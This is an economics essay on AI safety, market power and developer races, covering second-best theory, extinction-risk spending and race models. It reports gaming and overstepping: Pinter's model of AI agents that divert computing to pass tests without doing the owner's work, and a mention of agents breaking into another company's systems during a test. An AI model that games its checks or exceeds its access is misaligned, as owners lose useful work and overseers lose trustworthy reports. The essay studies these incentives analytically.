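Economists analyze such cases with the theory of second best. If a market violates two of the conditions for efficiency, correcting only one may make people worse off, and a further violation may make them better off. *A Note on the Origins of The General Theory of Second Best* (Gradoz, 2025) recounts that economists associate the theory with a 1956 article by Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster. *Theory of Second Best*, an encyclopedia entry, finds the idea earlier, in Vilfredo Pareto's writing on free trade at the beginning of the twentieth century.

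The theory gives no practical answer until somebody measures both market failures, the markup and the external harm. An essay from the F. A. Hayek Program dismisses its use in policy analysis as "filling imaginary economic boxes". That complaint is reasonable for AI, where both failures are so uncertain. But anyone who ignores the theory and corrects one failure at a time is also assuming that the other is small.

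James Buchanan applied this reasoning to pollution in 1969. The standard remedy for a harm such as pollution is a tax equal to the damage each unit causes. *Market-Based Emissions Regulation and Industry Dynamics* (Fowlie, Reguant and Ryan, 2013) describes Buchanan's objection that governments should use such a tax only in "situations of competition". A concentrated industry already produces too little, so the tax could cost buyers and sellers more than it saves the victims.

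In the running example, suppose each unit of access causes harm h to people outside the sale. A unit then costs society 20 + h, so it is worth supplying only if a buyer values it at least that much. Setting 100 − Q equal to 20 + h gives an efficient output of 80 − h.

Price-taking sellers still supply 80 units, which is h too many. The net loss to society rises from almost zero on the first excess unit to h on the last, so the total loss is ½h². The single seller still supplies 40 units, which differs from the efficient output by 40 − h, so the loss is ½(40 − h)². These formulas hold for harms of up to 80 per unit, above which no use is worth the harm it does.

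| Harm per unit | Efficient output | Loss with price-taking sellers | Loss with a single seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 0 | 800 |
| 20 | 60 | 200 | 200 |
| 40 | 40 | 800 | 0 |
| 60 | 20 | 1,800 | 200 |

Price-taking sellers give a better outcome than the single seller if the harm is below 20 per unit, and a worse one if it is above 20. The single seller's output is exactly right when the harm is 40 per unit. When the harm is 60 per unit, the single seller sells 20 units too many, and the total harm of 2,400 equals the combined gains of buyers and the seller, so society would be no worse off without the service.

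Buchanan's objection applies when the harm is 20 per unit. A tax of 20 per unit would make price-taking sellers supply the efficient 60 units. But the single seller would raise its price from 60 to 70 and sell only 30 units, and the loss would rise from 200 to 450. If the harm and the tax were both 60, the seller would supply 10 units instead of 40, and the loss would fall from 200 to 50. Oates and Strassmann argued in 1984 that the benefits of pollution taxes would usually be much larger than any loss from market power. In the example, whether the tax reduces the loss depends on how large the harm is.

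The table also does not show who bears the harm. When the harm is 40 per unit, the single seller's output causes no efficiency loss, but people who are not its customers suffer harm of 1,600 while the seller earns a profit of 1,600. Efficiency does not require the seller to compensate them.

### Evidence from the cement industry

Fowlie and colleagues tested Buchanan's argument on American producers of Portland cement. These companies emit a lot of carbon dioxide, and only a few compete in each region. The researchers used 25 years of data to estimate a model in which companies decide whether to enter or leave a regional market, how much capacity to build and how much cement to sell. They then simulated four policies:

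- The government auctions emissions permits, which has the same effect in the model as a carbon tax.
- It gives companies free permits based on their past production.
- It gives them free permits in proportion to their current production.
- It auctions permits and also taxes the carbon in imported cement.

*Can market based regulation reduce greenhouse gas emissions?*, in Microeconomic Insights, summarizes the version of the researchers' paper published in 2016. When the carbon price equaled the full harm from a ton of emissions, all four policies reduced total welfare if that harm was below $40. At $30, auctioning permits caused a loss of $18 billion.

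Market power was only one reason for these losses. Imports had recently supplied more than 20% of American cement, and the carbon price made some buyers switch to foreign producers that did not have to pay it. Inland markets give a clearer test of Buchanan's argument because imports rarely reach them. If a ton of carbon did $45 of harm, the best tax inland was $15, so market power alone was enough to justify a tax well below the harm. The best tax on the coast was $5, or $25 if the government also taxed imports. The $25 tax is higher than the inland one because coastal markets tend to be more competitive.

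The working paper shows that the losses depend heavily on how companies adjust over time. At a carbon price of $21, the loss from auctioning permits was negligible if companies kept their existing capacity. If they could close plants and cut investment, the loss exceeded $1 billion, because the remaining companies had fewer competitors.

If a high access price leads a user to switch from a developer that monitors for misuse to an open-weight model on a private server, the developer's sales fall but the harm may not. Similarly, imported cement can replace domestic cement without reducing total emissions.

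The cement example fits AI poorly in one important respect. The working paper explains Buchanan's argument with a diagram in which every unit of cement causes the same emissions, so a company can cut its emissions only by producing less. An AI developer can also reduce harm by making each use of its model less dangerous.

### Less use and safer use

Plott's *Externalities and Corrective Taxes* criticizes economists for proposing taxes on a factory's product when the harm comes from its smoke. A tax on the product makes the factory produce less, but gives it no reason to make the same goods with less smoke. Similarly, a high access price reduces how much people use a frontier model, but gives no reason to make that use less harmful.

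Suppose the developer in the example can reduce the harm from each unit by s, at a cost of s²/40 per unit. Each further reduction costs more than the last. Reducing the harm by 4 costs 0.4, while reducing it by 20 costs 10. Once the harm has been reduced by s, a small further reduction costs s/20 per unit of harm prevented. The efficient reduction is therefore 20, where preventing one more unit of harm costs 1.

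If the harm is 40 per unit without any safety effort, the efficient effort halves it. Each unit of access then costs society 50, made up of 20 to supply it, 10 for safety and 20 in remaining harm. The efficient output is 50 units.

| | Safety effort | Units sold | Harm to strangers | Total gains after harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price-taking sellers, no effort | 0 | 80 | 3,200 | 0 |
| Single seller, no effort | 0 | 40 | 1,600 | 800 |
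| The same 40 units with efficient effort | 20 | 40 | 800 | 1,200 |
| Efficient output and effort | 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 1,250 |

When output was the only choice, the single seller reached the best outcome only when the harm was 40 per unit. Now that safety is also a choice, the seller falls 450 short of the best outcome at that level of harm. Safety effort on the existing 40 units would recover 400 of this, and the additional sales that become worthwhile once the service is safer would recover the other 50.

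The seller has no commercial reason to make this effort. Its cost per unit would rise from 20 to 30, so it would charge 65 and sell 35 units, and its profit would fall from 1,600 to 1,225. Strangers would suffer 900 less harm. Market power gives the seller profits that it could spend on protecting strangers, and a developer with a public purpose might give up 375 in profit to do so.

The seller would make some effort if the same work also protected its customers. Suppose an agent that stays within its limits is safer for everyone, and customers would pay 0.25 for each unit of harm that strangers avoid. The seller would then choose an effort of 5, where preventing one more unit of harm costs 0.25. The efficient effort, which counts the benefit to both groups, would be 25.

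Low sales can also make safety work less worthwhile. Suppose the developer can pay 900 once for training that lowers the harm per unit from 40 to 20. If the developer is a single seller that restricts output to 40 units, the training prevents only 800 of harm, so it isn't worth the cost. If output instead rose to 60 units, the efficient level with the training, total gains after paying for it would be 900, compared with 800 without it.

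### Harm that high prices do not reduce

A high access price can offset external harm only if the harm falls when paid use falls. Even then, the high price removes the uses that buyers value least, which may not be the most dangerous. An attacker who hopes to extort a hospital may value access at far more than 60 and need very little of it.

The worst harms might come from a single user. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) gives the example of someone who uses AI to design a virus far deadlier and more contagious than smallpox. Suppose a model has 10 million users and one user in a million would attempt such an attack and succeed. The chance of at least one attack is then above 99.99%. If a higher price halves the number of users, including the attackers, the chance is still above 99%. If only one user in 100 million were an attacker, halving the number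 of users would reduce the chance from 9.5% to 4.9%. So high prices reduce this kind of risk substantially only when it is already fairly low.

In slides from August 2025, Jones suggests that nuclear weapons are manageable because they are so rare. Gilson (2026) quotes him asking whether anyone could ensure that "nobody pushes the red button" if eight billion people had access to it. Even if access cost more, many people could still afford it.

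Access prices also have no direct effect on harm that occurs before a model goes on sale. Attackers could steal the model's trained parameters, or agents running on it could break into another company's systems during a test, as OpenAI's did. Internal use creates similar risks. In the example, a developer that uses its own model pays the cost of 20 rather than the price of 60, so its market power doesn't discourage that use.

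Training, research and internal use make up a large part of the business. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent more than twice as much on computing for them in the first half of 2026 as it did on serving paying customers. Market power may even increase the risk from training, since a seller that can charge more for a better model has more reason to train one.

A subscription fee doesn't discourage additional use by people who have already paid it, even if the seller has complete control over the fee. If a subscription has no usage limits and no charge per unit, buyers in the example take 100 units. When the harm is 40 per unit, that is 60 more than the efficient amount, and the loss is 1,800. Free chatbots have the same problem. A seller that charges a fee plus 20 per unit supplies 80 units, so it causes the same loss of 800 as price-taking sellers. Pricing plans that eliminate the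 deadweight loss from restricted output therefore also eliminate the protection that the restriction gives to people who aren't customers.

Some uses protect outsiders. For example, a hospital might use a model to find weaknesses in its network, which would make its patients safer. If each unit of access brought outsiders a benefit of 20, the efficient output would be 100 units. The single seller would still supply 40, and the loss would be 1,800, compared with 200 for price-taking sellers. High prices would then worsen the underuse that arises because buyers ignore the benefit to outsiders.

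### How much would be worth spending to prevent extinction?

The harm figures in the running example are invented. Jones uses a simple model to estimate how much society should spend to reduce the risk that AI causes human extinction. He assumes that companies will develop advanced AI, so he doesn't consider whether it would be better to stop or slow its development.

In his model, a typical person divides income between consumption c and spending x on reducing the risk, and chooses x to maximize

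u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV

Here u(c) is the satisfaction from current consumption and δ(x) is the chance of extinction at the end of the period. V is the value of the rest of the person's life if extinction doesn't happen, and β discounts it because it lies in the future. Spending is at its best level when another dollar of consumption is worth as much as the extra chance of survival that the dollar would buy. This gives

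spending ÷ consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones starts with a cautious guess of 0.01 for effectiveness and a risk of 1%. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, which is about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. Multiplying 0.01, 1% and 180 gives 1.8%.

In his full calculation, effectiveness depends on how much people spend. In the baseline case, the best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the extinction risk from 1% to 0.67%. The table shows how the results change when he changes one assumption at a time.

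| Assumption | Baseline | Alternative | Best spending under the alternative, % of GDP a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction without spending | 1% | 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Share of the risk that unlimited spending could remove | 50% | 20% | 5.9 |
| Part of this removable risk that one year's GDP would remove | 50% | 20% | 7.2 |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5 million | 8.3 |
| Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 20 | 10.2 |
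| Future people counted | None | As many as are alive today | 29.5 |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with a range of values for the main assumptions, including extinction risks from 0 to 2%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the simulations and zero in 33.1%. When he allowed for risks of up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%. That wider range is closer to the views of the AI researchers he cites, whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question.

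The 8.1% figure averages the best choices of people who each know how dangerous AI is and how well spending works. A real government has to choose before it knows either, so the average is not a spending recommendation. The weakest assumption is that spending a year's GDP on safety would remove half of the removable risk, because there is no good evidence on how much safety spending lowers the chance of extinction. If spending were a fifth as effective as in the baseline, the best amount would be close to zero by Jones's approximation.

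The calculation is stronger evidence that spending should rise than it is for any particular amount. Jones told Gilson that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now", and even 1% of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was about $33 billion, so developers could not cover that much from what customers currently pay for access.

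Jones reaches these figures without counting future generations, but they don't show that selfish people would pay for this protection voluntarily, because the calculation assumes that everyone contributes. By his approximation, if every American spent one dollar in the baseline case, starting from no spending, each would gain about three dollars' worth of safety, while someone who spent that dollar alone would gain about a hundred-millionth of a dollar. Jones concludes that the outcome without intervention is "almost certainly Pareto inefficient".

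A developer's owners would die in such a catastrophe too, which gives them some reason to prevent it. But 10,000 owners would be only about a millionth of the eight billion people at risk.

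## Would safety be efficient if every firm took prices as given?

Price-taking sellers in the running example supplied the efficient 80 units when access harmed nobody, and too many when it harmed strangers. Removing market power would therefore not protect people outside the sale. It may not be enough for companies that use AI themselves either, even though they lose money when it fails to do its job. The first welfare theorem requires other conditions besides price-taking, and these can fail even when no company has power over prices.

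### Price changes and hidden quality

Greenwald and Stiglitz (1986), in *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets*, start by distinguishing direct effects from price effects. A factory's smoke harms its neighbors directly. If the factory hires more workers, it affects other employers only by pushing up the wage. Economists call this price effect a pecuniary externality, and it normally causes no inefficiency.

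There are two reasons for this. First, workers gain what employers lose by paying the higher wage. Second, although employers hire fewer people, this hardly changes their profits when the wage increase is small, because the last worker each employer had hired brought in only as much as he or she cost.

This reasoning fails if the market already has a distortion, such as hidden quality. Suppose the price-taking sellers in the running example could add a protection that costs 4 per unit and is worth 10 to the buyer, but buyers know only the average quality across all sellers. A seller that added the protection would bear the cost but could not charge more, because one small seller barely changes the average. No seller adds it, and total gains stay at 3,200. If every seller added it, each unit would cost 24, demand would be P = 110 − Q, and buyers would take 86 units, for total gains of 3,698.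 Total gains are therefore 498 lower than they could be, even though no seller has market power and no third party is harmed.

Greenwald and Stiglitz treat average quality as an externality, like smoke, because it affects buyers and no single seller takes that effect into account. They find that any small tax or subsidy that raises average quality is beneficial. The sellers who respond by offering better goods were almost indifferent beforehand, so they give up very little, while every buyer gains.

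They derive a general test for a small tax, starting from a market with no taxes:

net gain = Πₜ − Bₜ

Πₜ is the change in total profits, and Bₜ is the change in the money households would need to stay as well off as before. Both terms count only changes caused by things that people and firms cannot choose for themselves, such as pollution or average quality. The market can be efficient only if the two terms cancel for every tax, which is unlikely. With imperfect information or missing markets, there is almost always some tax or subsidy that could make everyone better off.

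A market is missing when people cannot trade something they care about. The handbook chapter *Incomplete Markets* (1991) points out that the concept, in its broadest sense, covers externalities and public goods, so it includes external safety. *Pecuniary Externalities Do Matter when Contingent Claims Markets are Incomplete* (Lee and Zeckhauser, 1982) linked price effects to one kind of missing market, the market for contracts that pay out only if a particular event occurs. *The Invisible Hand and Modern Welfare Economics* (Stiglitz, 1991) reassessed both welfare theorems in light of Stiglitz's result with Greenwald.

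Greenwald and Stiglitz assume that firms and consumers are competitive, so more competition would not overturn their result. They show that a helpful tax exists but not that the gain from it would be large, and they acknowledge in a footnote that they ignore the politics of adopting it.

### An AI agent that pursues profit and a score

In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), Gabor Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, models competitive firms whose AI agents don't fully share their owners' goals. Each firm is too small to affect prices or wages.

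Each firm gives an AI agent a fixed amount of computing capacity, A. The agent uses an amount a for useful work and diverts the rest, b, to an unauthorized task that raises a proxy score. At a software company, for example, the agent might find a way to pass tests without writing the software the owner wanted. The owner knows what the agent is pursuing but can't control how it uses the capacity. After the agent has divided the capacity, the owner hires workers, and then an event that affects all firms may destroy part of their output.

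The agent chooses b to maximize

m(X) × Π(A − b) + ψ × log(1 + b/b₀)

Π(A − b) is the firm's profit when the agent leaves A − b for useful work. X is the total capacity that agents divert, and m(X) is the share of profit that firms expect to keep after the shared loss. ψ is the weight on the score, and b₀ determines how quickly further diversion stops adding to the score.

The chance of the shared loss is

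q = 1 − e^(−ξX)

where ξ measures how strongly diversion raises the risk. If a fraction ρ of output survives the loss, then m = 1 − q + ρq. Pinter cites the Hugging Face breach as an example of how one company's agents can harm another company. A single agent in the model is too small to change X, so it ignores its own effect on the risk.

If the agent diverts any capacity, it continues until

m(X) × Π′(a) = ψ ÷ (b₀ + b)

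The left side is the expected profit the firm loses when the agent diverts one more unit, and the right side is what that unit adds to the score. If the lost profit exceeds the gain in score even for the first unit, the agent diverts nothing. An agent with a misaligned objective may therefore behave well if useful work is profitable enough.

### How wages restrain diversion

Suppose all agents divert more. Firms now have less useful AI for their workers to use, so they want fewer workers at the current wage. The number of workers is fixed in the model, so the wage falls until firms want to employ all of them again. The lower wage makes the remaining useful capacity more profitable, so an agent gives up more profit by diverting another unit.

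In Pinter's first numerical example, one more unit of useful capacity adds profit at a rate of 0.20 when agents divert nothing. If they divert half the capacity, his formulas give a rate of 0.32 when the wage is unchanged and 0.35 after the wage has fallen by about 13%. Most of the restraint in this example therefore comes from useful capacity becoming scarcer inside each firm, and the rest comes from the lower wage.

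Shared risk works in the opposite direction, because diversion by some agents encourages diversion by others. As diversion rises, a loss becomes more likely and firms expect to keep less of their profit. But an agent gets credit for passing a test today even if its firm loses income later, so useful work becomes less attractive compared with raising the score.

The model can have several equilibria for a given amount of capacity, but only because the chance of a loss depends on diversion. In Pinter's example with three equilibria, total capacity is 1 and a shared loss destroys 99% of output. The first row of the table gives his results, and the other rows follow from his formulas.

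| | Low diversion | Middle | High diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity diverted | 0.03 | 0.35 | 0.87 |
| Chance of a shared loss | 14% | 83% | 99% |
| Output before any loss | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| Share of profit that firms expect to keep | 86% | 18% | 2% |

The agents' expectations are correct in all three cases. If they expect little diversion, they divert little because profit is worth protecting, but if they expect an almost certain loss, they have little reason to do useful work. People are best off with low diversion, but competitive pricing doesn't guarantee that outcome.

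The middle equilibrium is unstable in the limited sense that if agents expected slightly more diversion than 0.35 and kept updating their expectations, they would move toward 0.87. Pinter doesn't model how an actual economy would move from one equilibrium to another. But he does show that raising the weight on the score in the agents' objective by about 18% would remove the good outcome, leaving only an equilibrium with high diversion.

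### Why competitive firms install too much capacity

Pinter then lets owners decide how much AI capacity to install. One example uses a milder loss, which destroys half of output. Competitive firms install a capacity of 1, but human welfare is highest at about 0.86. At a capacity of 1, agents divert about a third of the capacity and the chance of a loss is about 7%.

Owners invest until the benefit they expect from another unit of capacity equals its cost, which is 0.20 in the model's measure of human satisfaction. The benefit to society from that unit is only 0.14. Pinter divides this difference into three gaps. The shares in the table follow from his formulas and apply only to this example.

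| Gap | What an individual owner leaves out | Share of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Price | When all firms expand, wages rise, useful work becomes less profitable and agents divert more | 20% |
| Incentive | More diversion raises the shared risk, which leads agents to divert still more | 5% |
| Direct risk | Everyone faces a higher chance of losing output | 75% |

The direct risk gap is an ordinary externality, like the harm to strangers in the running example. The price gap is the kind of effect Greenwald and Stiglitz describe. Normally a small wage increase would only transfer money from owners to workers. Here it also changes what the agents do, and the agents were not choosing what is best for people. An agent that has balanced profit against its score loses almost nothing by moving a little capacity back to useful work, but people gain output they value.

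Insurance doesn't solve the problem, because no contract makes an owner pay for raising everyone else's risk. Households in the model can trade contracts that pay out if the shared loss occurs, but these only lead investors to take their own exposure into account. All three gaps would disappear if owners could stop their agents from diverting capacity.

By Pinter's formulas, correcting the market in this example by reducing capacity from 1 to 0.86 is worth only about as much as a 0.2% increase in consumption. The price gap disappears if owners commit to hiring workers before the agents divide up the capacity, because the owners then take account of how hiring affects the agents. The gaps caused by shared risk remain, so a small cut in capacity still raises welfare.

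### When the market installs too little

A second sector can reverse this result. Suppose one group of firms makes software, another makes devices, and the final product needs both. Extra AI capacity in the device sector increases the supply of devices, which makes software relatively scarce and raises its price. Useful work on software becomes more profitable, so the software agents divert less.

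In Pinter's example, agents divert about 61% of the software sector's capacity but only 0.25% of the device sector's. A small expansion in devices lowers total diversion and raises welfare, while a small expansion in software raises diversion and lowers welfare. Device makers invest too little because part of the benefit goes to software firms. About 94% of the welfare gain comes from the price effect, and shared risk contributes little.

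Pinter repeats the calculation with 27 combinations of weights on the agents' scores. Expanding the device sector raises welfare in 25 of them but reduces total diversion in only 14. In the other 11 cases where welfare rises, the extra production is worth more than the additional risk. A regulator that judged AI investment only by diversion would therefore get some of these cases wrong.

The reversal occurs only if buyers cannot easily replace one good with the other. If they can, a shortage of software raises its price only a little, and the higher wage from expansion matters more. But when the goods complement each other, a uniform limit on AI capacity would restrict the sector that should grow as well as the one that should shrink.

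### Verification and common control

In another version of the model, owners can pay for verification, such as hidden tests that make it harder for an agent to earn credit for software that doesn't work. If capacity stays the same, more verification reduces diversion, but it may not raise welfare, because owners may already be buying too much of it.

Taking the current wage as given, each owner expects verification to free capacity for useful work. But when all firms verify more, they want more workers and the wage rises, which makes useful work less profitable and brings back some of the diversion. If there is no shared risk, each owner therefore overestimates the benefit of verification, and welfare would rise if all firms verified slightly less.

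When risk is shared, verification also lowers the chance of a loss for everyone, so its overall effect could go either way. By Pinter's formulas, the benefits from lower risk in his numerical example are about four times as large as the wage effect, so more verification would raise welfare. He also proves that moving a little spending from capacity to verification raises welfare under certain conditions, including that owners have already chosen the mix that is best for them. Welfare rises because diversion falls without any loss of useful output.

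Pinter also drops the assumption that every agent is too small to matter. Suppose one outside provider controls the AI agents of many firms. It recognizes that diversion lowers the wages its clients pay, which makes diversion more attractive. It also recognizes that diversion puts all of its clients' profits at risk, which makes diversion less attractive. If it controls a share α of firms, the expected profit that an agent weighs against its score changes by the factor

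1 − ℓα + α(1 − ℓ)ea/γ

Here ℓ is the share of output that goes to wages, γ is the percentage by which output rises when useful AI rises by 1%, and e measures how quickly the expected share of retained profit falls as diversion increases. A factor below 1 leads to more diversion, and a factor above 1 leads to less.

Both cases arise in Pinter's examples. When a loss destroys half of output, the wage effect is stronger, so putting somewhat more firms under one controller would increase diversion. In the low-diversion equilibrium of the example with a 99% loss, the shared risk matters far more, so the same change would reduce diversion. In that case, splitting up a large controller to restore price-taking could make everyone less safe. This is another second-best problem, because removing the controller's influence over wages leaves the shared risk uncorrected.

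### How far the model applies to real AI

Pinter's working paper first circulated in October 2026 and was revised in November with a request for comments. Its results may change, and Pinter writes that the views in it are not necessarily those of the Bank for International Settlements.

Part of the argument assumes that a shared loss doesn't affect the agent's score. If the loss reduced the score and profits by the same proportion, the risk would no longer encourage diversion, though the direct harm to other people would remain. The assumption is reasonable for an agent that cares only about passing today's test, but less so for one whose score depends on the company staying in business.

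The model also has no frontier developers and no access prices. Firms already own their computing capacity, and they cannot replace an unreliable agent with a competitor's. In a real market, a company whose agent kept gaming tests could switch to another model, and Pinter suggests studying whether this would discipline AI providers. Switching would help only if companies could detect the problem, and it would still give them no reason to account for the harm their agents cause to others.

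In the main model, shared risk depends only on total diverted capacity. A thousand agents gaming minor tests therefore create the same risk as one agent that uses the same total capacity to break into another company. Pinter relaxes this assumption across sectors and finds a case in which total diversion falls while risk rises. But the model doesn't cover a catastrophe that a single agent could cause, and it assumes that some output always survives.

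No data exist for setting the model's parameters, so Pinter asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash for estimates, collecting three responses from each. They considered 10,000 imaginary British software firms over one year. Most of them estimated how much capacity agents would divert if there were no shared risk. They also estimated the chance of a shared loss if agents diverted 10% of capacity, and how much income would survive it.

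Their central estimates implied that agents would divert between 1.0% and 6.6% of capacity, with a 0.1–1.3% chance of a shared loss. Each of the 12 sets of estimates gave a single equilibrium, and shared risk added at most 0.13 percentage points to diversion. These figures are weak evidence that the danger is small. Pinter points out that most of the models had supplied low diversion themselves, so it was largely an input. The responses also defined diversion differently, and he could not verify the exact model versions. Models trained on much of the same text may share errors, so 12 responses are weaker evidence than the judgments of 12 independent experts.

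The models' pessimistic scenarios were very different. In two of the 36, the implied chance of a shared loss was about 68% and 83%. Pinter also found three equilibria by combining values from the ranges in one response, although no model had proposed that combination. The estimates therefore leave open how much price-taking firms would lose by neglecting shared risk.

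## Does rivalry between developers raise or lower safety?

The firms in Pinter's model are too small to affect one another, but a frontier developer must consider what a few large rivals will do. If it spends two more months testing a model, a rival may release a similar one first and win customers. Rivalry also lowers profits, and a company that expects little future profit has less to lose from a disaster. Both effects suggest that competition makes AI less safe.

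But rivals also give customers another seller to turn to. In the hospital example, the threat of losing customers could not deter a single seller from cheating, because it could still sell them basic access after they caught it. A company without rivals may also grow careless. Schmitz's protected producers of iron ore and cement let their costs rise, and a protected developer might likewise let its precautions slip.

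Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, give reasons why rivalry could lower or raise safety, but don't estimate which matter more. They worry that competitive pressure will lead developers to skimp on safety research and release dangerous capabilities before society has guardrails. A small number of developers would also be easier to monitor, and Vipra and Korinek would prefer a monopoly under a responsible developer to "breakneck competition". But monopoly profits could pay for more powerful models sooner, and a dominant company could corner the supply of chips and talent. It would also have more money to lobby against safety rules.

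The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also warns that competitive pressure can lead developers to put speed ahead of managing risks. The formal models describe the conditions that make this likely.

### The original race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) studies AI safety by modeling development as a race, much as economists have modeled patent races since the 1970s. In the model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so more safety lowers a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

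A working AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. When e is 1, losing the race is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more than losing to an equally careful rival, so the expected gain is ε × s × e/μ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is now more likely to fail, which costs ε/n. The gain and the cost are equal when

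s = μ ÷ (e × n)

or the team chooses full safety if this number is above 1. More teams and more enmity both reduce safety. A larger μ increases it, because capability then decides more of the race and a team gains less by cutting corners.

The table applies their formulas to a case where μ is 2 and e is 1.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster with two teams | Chance of disaster with five teams |
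|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Halving the enmity reduces the 60% to 20%. Knowledge makes the race more dangerous in this example because a team that knows it is weak takes more risks to catch up. When everyone's capability is public, the leader sets its safety at its lead divided by e, again up to a maximum of 1, so a leader with a close rival is less careful than one that is far ahead.

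Adding teams doesn't always increase the danger. If teams know only their own capability, μ is 5 and e is 0.5, the chance of a disaster falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants raced an opponent and chose between safe and unsafe development. Those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and participants also responded to their opponent's last choice. People playing a game don't face the consequences that a company's directors do, so the experiment is better evidence of the direction of the effect of falling behind than of its size.

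Armstrong and colleagues model a single race and leave out customers, who could refuse to buy an unsafe AI. Real developers release models every few months, and a company that loses one round can win the next.

### A race between two developers

The source of the incentive is easier to see in a smaller game. Two developers compete for a prize of 100, and each can be careful or fast. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning. A fast developer beats a careful one 80% of the time. A careful winner causes no harm, but a fast winner has a 10% chance of causing a disaster in which each developer loses 100 and society loses 10,000.

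If only one developer is fast, it expects to gain 80 from the prize. The chance of a disaster is 80% × 10%, or 8%, so its expected loss is 8 and its payoff is 72. The careful developer expects 20 from the prize and loses the same 8, because the disaster harms both.

| | Both careful | One fast, one careful | Both fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff of a careful developer | 50 | 12 | – |
| Payoff of a fast developer | – | 72 | 40 |
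| Chance of a disaster | 0 | 8% | 10% |
| Expected cost to society | 0 | 800 | 1,000 |

Each developer does better by choosing speed, whatever the other does. Speed brings it 72 instead of 50 against a careful rival, and 40 instead of 12 against a fast one. Both therefore choose speed and get 40 each, although each would get 50 if both were careful. This happens even if both judge the risk correctly and care about it.

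If only one of the developers remains, it wins the prize at any speed, so it has no reason to hurry. But it would lose only 100 in a disaster, so with a 10% chance of disaster it would pay at most 10 for the precautions that make its model safe, while society would pay up to 1,000. The monopolist would therefore take the precautions if they cost 5 but skip them if they cost 50, saving itself 50 and leaving society with an expected loss of 1,000.

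Customers can change the result by paying more for the winner's model if the winner was careful. Once this premium reaches 44, both developers can settle on being careful, because each then expects at least 72 from staying careful. But if one developer expects the other to be fast, being careful is worthwhile only if the premium is at least 140. Customers might pay such a premium to protect themselves, but they have little reason to pay it to protect strangers.

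Developers also have less reason to race when they would lose more in a disaster. If each lost 375 instead of 100, neither would gain by choosing speed as long as the other was careful. A developer with a very profitable business has more to lose, so strong competition could make a race more likely by reducing profits. But up to a loss of 1,500, each would still choose speed if it expected the other to. The threshold is this high because a disaster hurts both developers, whoever causes it, and being careful when the other is fast only reduces the chance of disaster from 10% to 8%.

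If only the developer at fault suffered the loss, a developer would do better to take care, even against a fast rival, once the loss exceeded 600. Customers could help confine the loss to the developer at fault by identifying which one caused a disaster and moving to its competitor. The argument that rivalry improves safety depends on this ability to identify and punish the developer responsible.

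### How the number of developers affects the race

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study how companies divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. They find that dividing the industry's resources among more companies shifts those resources toward speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

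They also find a critical market size above which companies keep racing even though they expect to lose from achieving AGI. The two-developer game can produce the same result. Suppose both developers are fast and each would lose 600 in a disaster. Each expects to gain 50 from the prize and lose 60 from a disaster, for a payoff of −10. If one switched to being careful, its payoff would be −28. If it left the race while its rival stayed fast, its payoff would be −60, since it would still suffer in a disaster but could no longer win. Dziuda gives this explanation in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. It would explain why some executives warn about catastrophic risks while spending billions on the technology, and it gives them a selfish reason to support rules that bind everyone.

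In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are few competitors, it can also make AGI safer, because companies spend part of the extra money on safety. Reducing companies' resources in that case could delay AGI but make it less safe.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the race between developers with illustrative numbers. The model covers the period from when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides what share of its computing power to devote to more capable models. Faster progress leaves less time for safety research, and a catastrophe at any lab destroys the future value of every lab.

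A lab slows down if another month of delay reduces the total risk by more than the month costs it. With N equally matched labs, the required reduction is

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

Here r is the monthly discount rate, the rate at which profits lose value as they are delayed. κ measures how much a month's lead improves a lab's odds of winning, and π is the share of the industry's future value that goes to the winner. N multiplies r because each lab ignores the risk that its speed creates for the others. The second term is the value of getting ahead of the other labs.

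Gan sets r at 0.25%, κ at 0.075 and π at one half. With these values, three labs require a reduction of about 8.3% in cumulative hazard (the running total of monthly risk) to accept another month's delay. A common rule that served the labs' joint interests would require only 0.25%, and the two rules lead to very different outcomes.

| | Share of computing devoted to capability | Length of the period in months | Chance of catastrophe |
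|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs race | 11% | 28 | 53% |
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Four labs race | 95% | 15 | 81% |
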